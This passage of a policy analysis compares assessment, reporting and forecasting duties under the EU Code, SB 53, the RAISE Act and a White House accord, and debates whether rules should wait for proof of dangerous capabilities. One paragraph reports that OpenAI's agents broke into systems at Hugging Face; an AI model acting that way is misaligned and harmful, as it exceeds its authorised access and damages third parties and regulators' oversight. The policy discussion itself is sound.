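| EU Code | Full assessment before release | New assessment before a material change reaches customers; reports at least every six months for top models | Partly, through lighter tests and security during development | Estimated dates for higher tiers, a 12-month outlook and six-month plans |
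| SB 53 | Published report | New report for a substantially modified version | Yes, with regular summaries to the state | No forecast required |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53 | No forecast required |
| White House accord | Monitoring and outside audit | Depends on the standards due in January | Depends on the standards due in January | No forecast among the four deadlines |

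### Should the law wait for proof?

One view is that the law should bind developers only once tests have shown that a model has a dangerous capability. Companies need to know which rules apply to them, and courts need evidence that both sides can examine, but forecasts provide neither. Competent forecasters can disagree by months about when a model will reach a threshold, and a regulator that fines a company for leaving too small a safety margin may be relying on hindsight. It also seems unfair to restrict a harmless model because a later one might be dangerous. Large developers can afford the extra assessments more easily than smaller ones.

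Anthropic (2026) has proposed a version of this for federal law, which would cover models that are capable enough and come from companies above certain revenue and spending thresholds. This would exempt companies whose models are far from dangerous, but somebody would have to determine how capable each model was.

The main argument against waiting for proof is that it often comes too late to prevent the harm. Gao reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned about it from a company blog post. Under the Code, companies have up to five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and even a prompt report reaches the regulator only after the breach has happened.

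Waiting for proof can also be unfair, because it rewards weak testing. Suppose two companies have equally capable models. One tests its model with 50 million tokens per task and finds that it can break into corporate networks. The other stops at 2 million tokens and finds nothing. If the law applies only to demonstrated capabilities, the more careful company faces restrictions and the other does not. The elicitation standard in Appendix 3 should reduce this problem, but it sets no minimum figures, so companies still have wide discretion over how much they test.

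Some rules set clear requirements before a dangerous capability has been shown. A company knows before training whether its model will use more than 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, and a six-month deadline is easy to check. However, training compute is a poor measure of danger, since a small model trained to imitate a dangerous one may fall below the limit. These triggers are better suited to deciding who has to test and report than which models a company may release.

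The case for waiting until a capability is shown is strongest for a ban or a recall, because either can deprive many users of a harmless product. It is much weaker for duties to report plans, protect weights or test again by a certain date, because these impose a smaller burden if the forecast is wrong. The Code mostly follows this division, except that Measure 4.2 can require a company to hold back a model whose risks it expects to become unacceptable soon.

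The AI Office could ask companies to express their safety margins in months of expected progress. This could make the margins more predictable without setting one figure for every risk. If a company's margin was shorter than the six months it can leave between reports, it would then have to test sooner or show that its safeguards could handle a more capable model.
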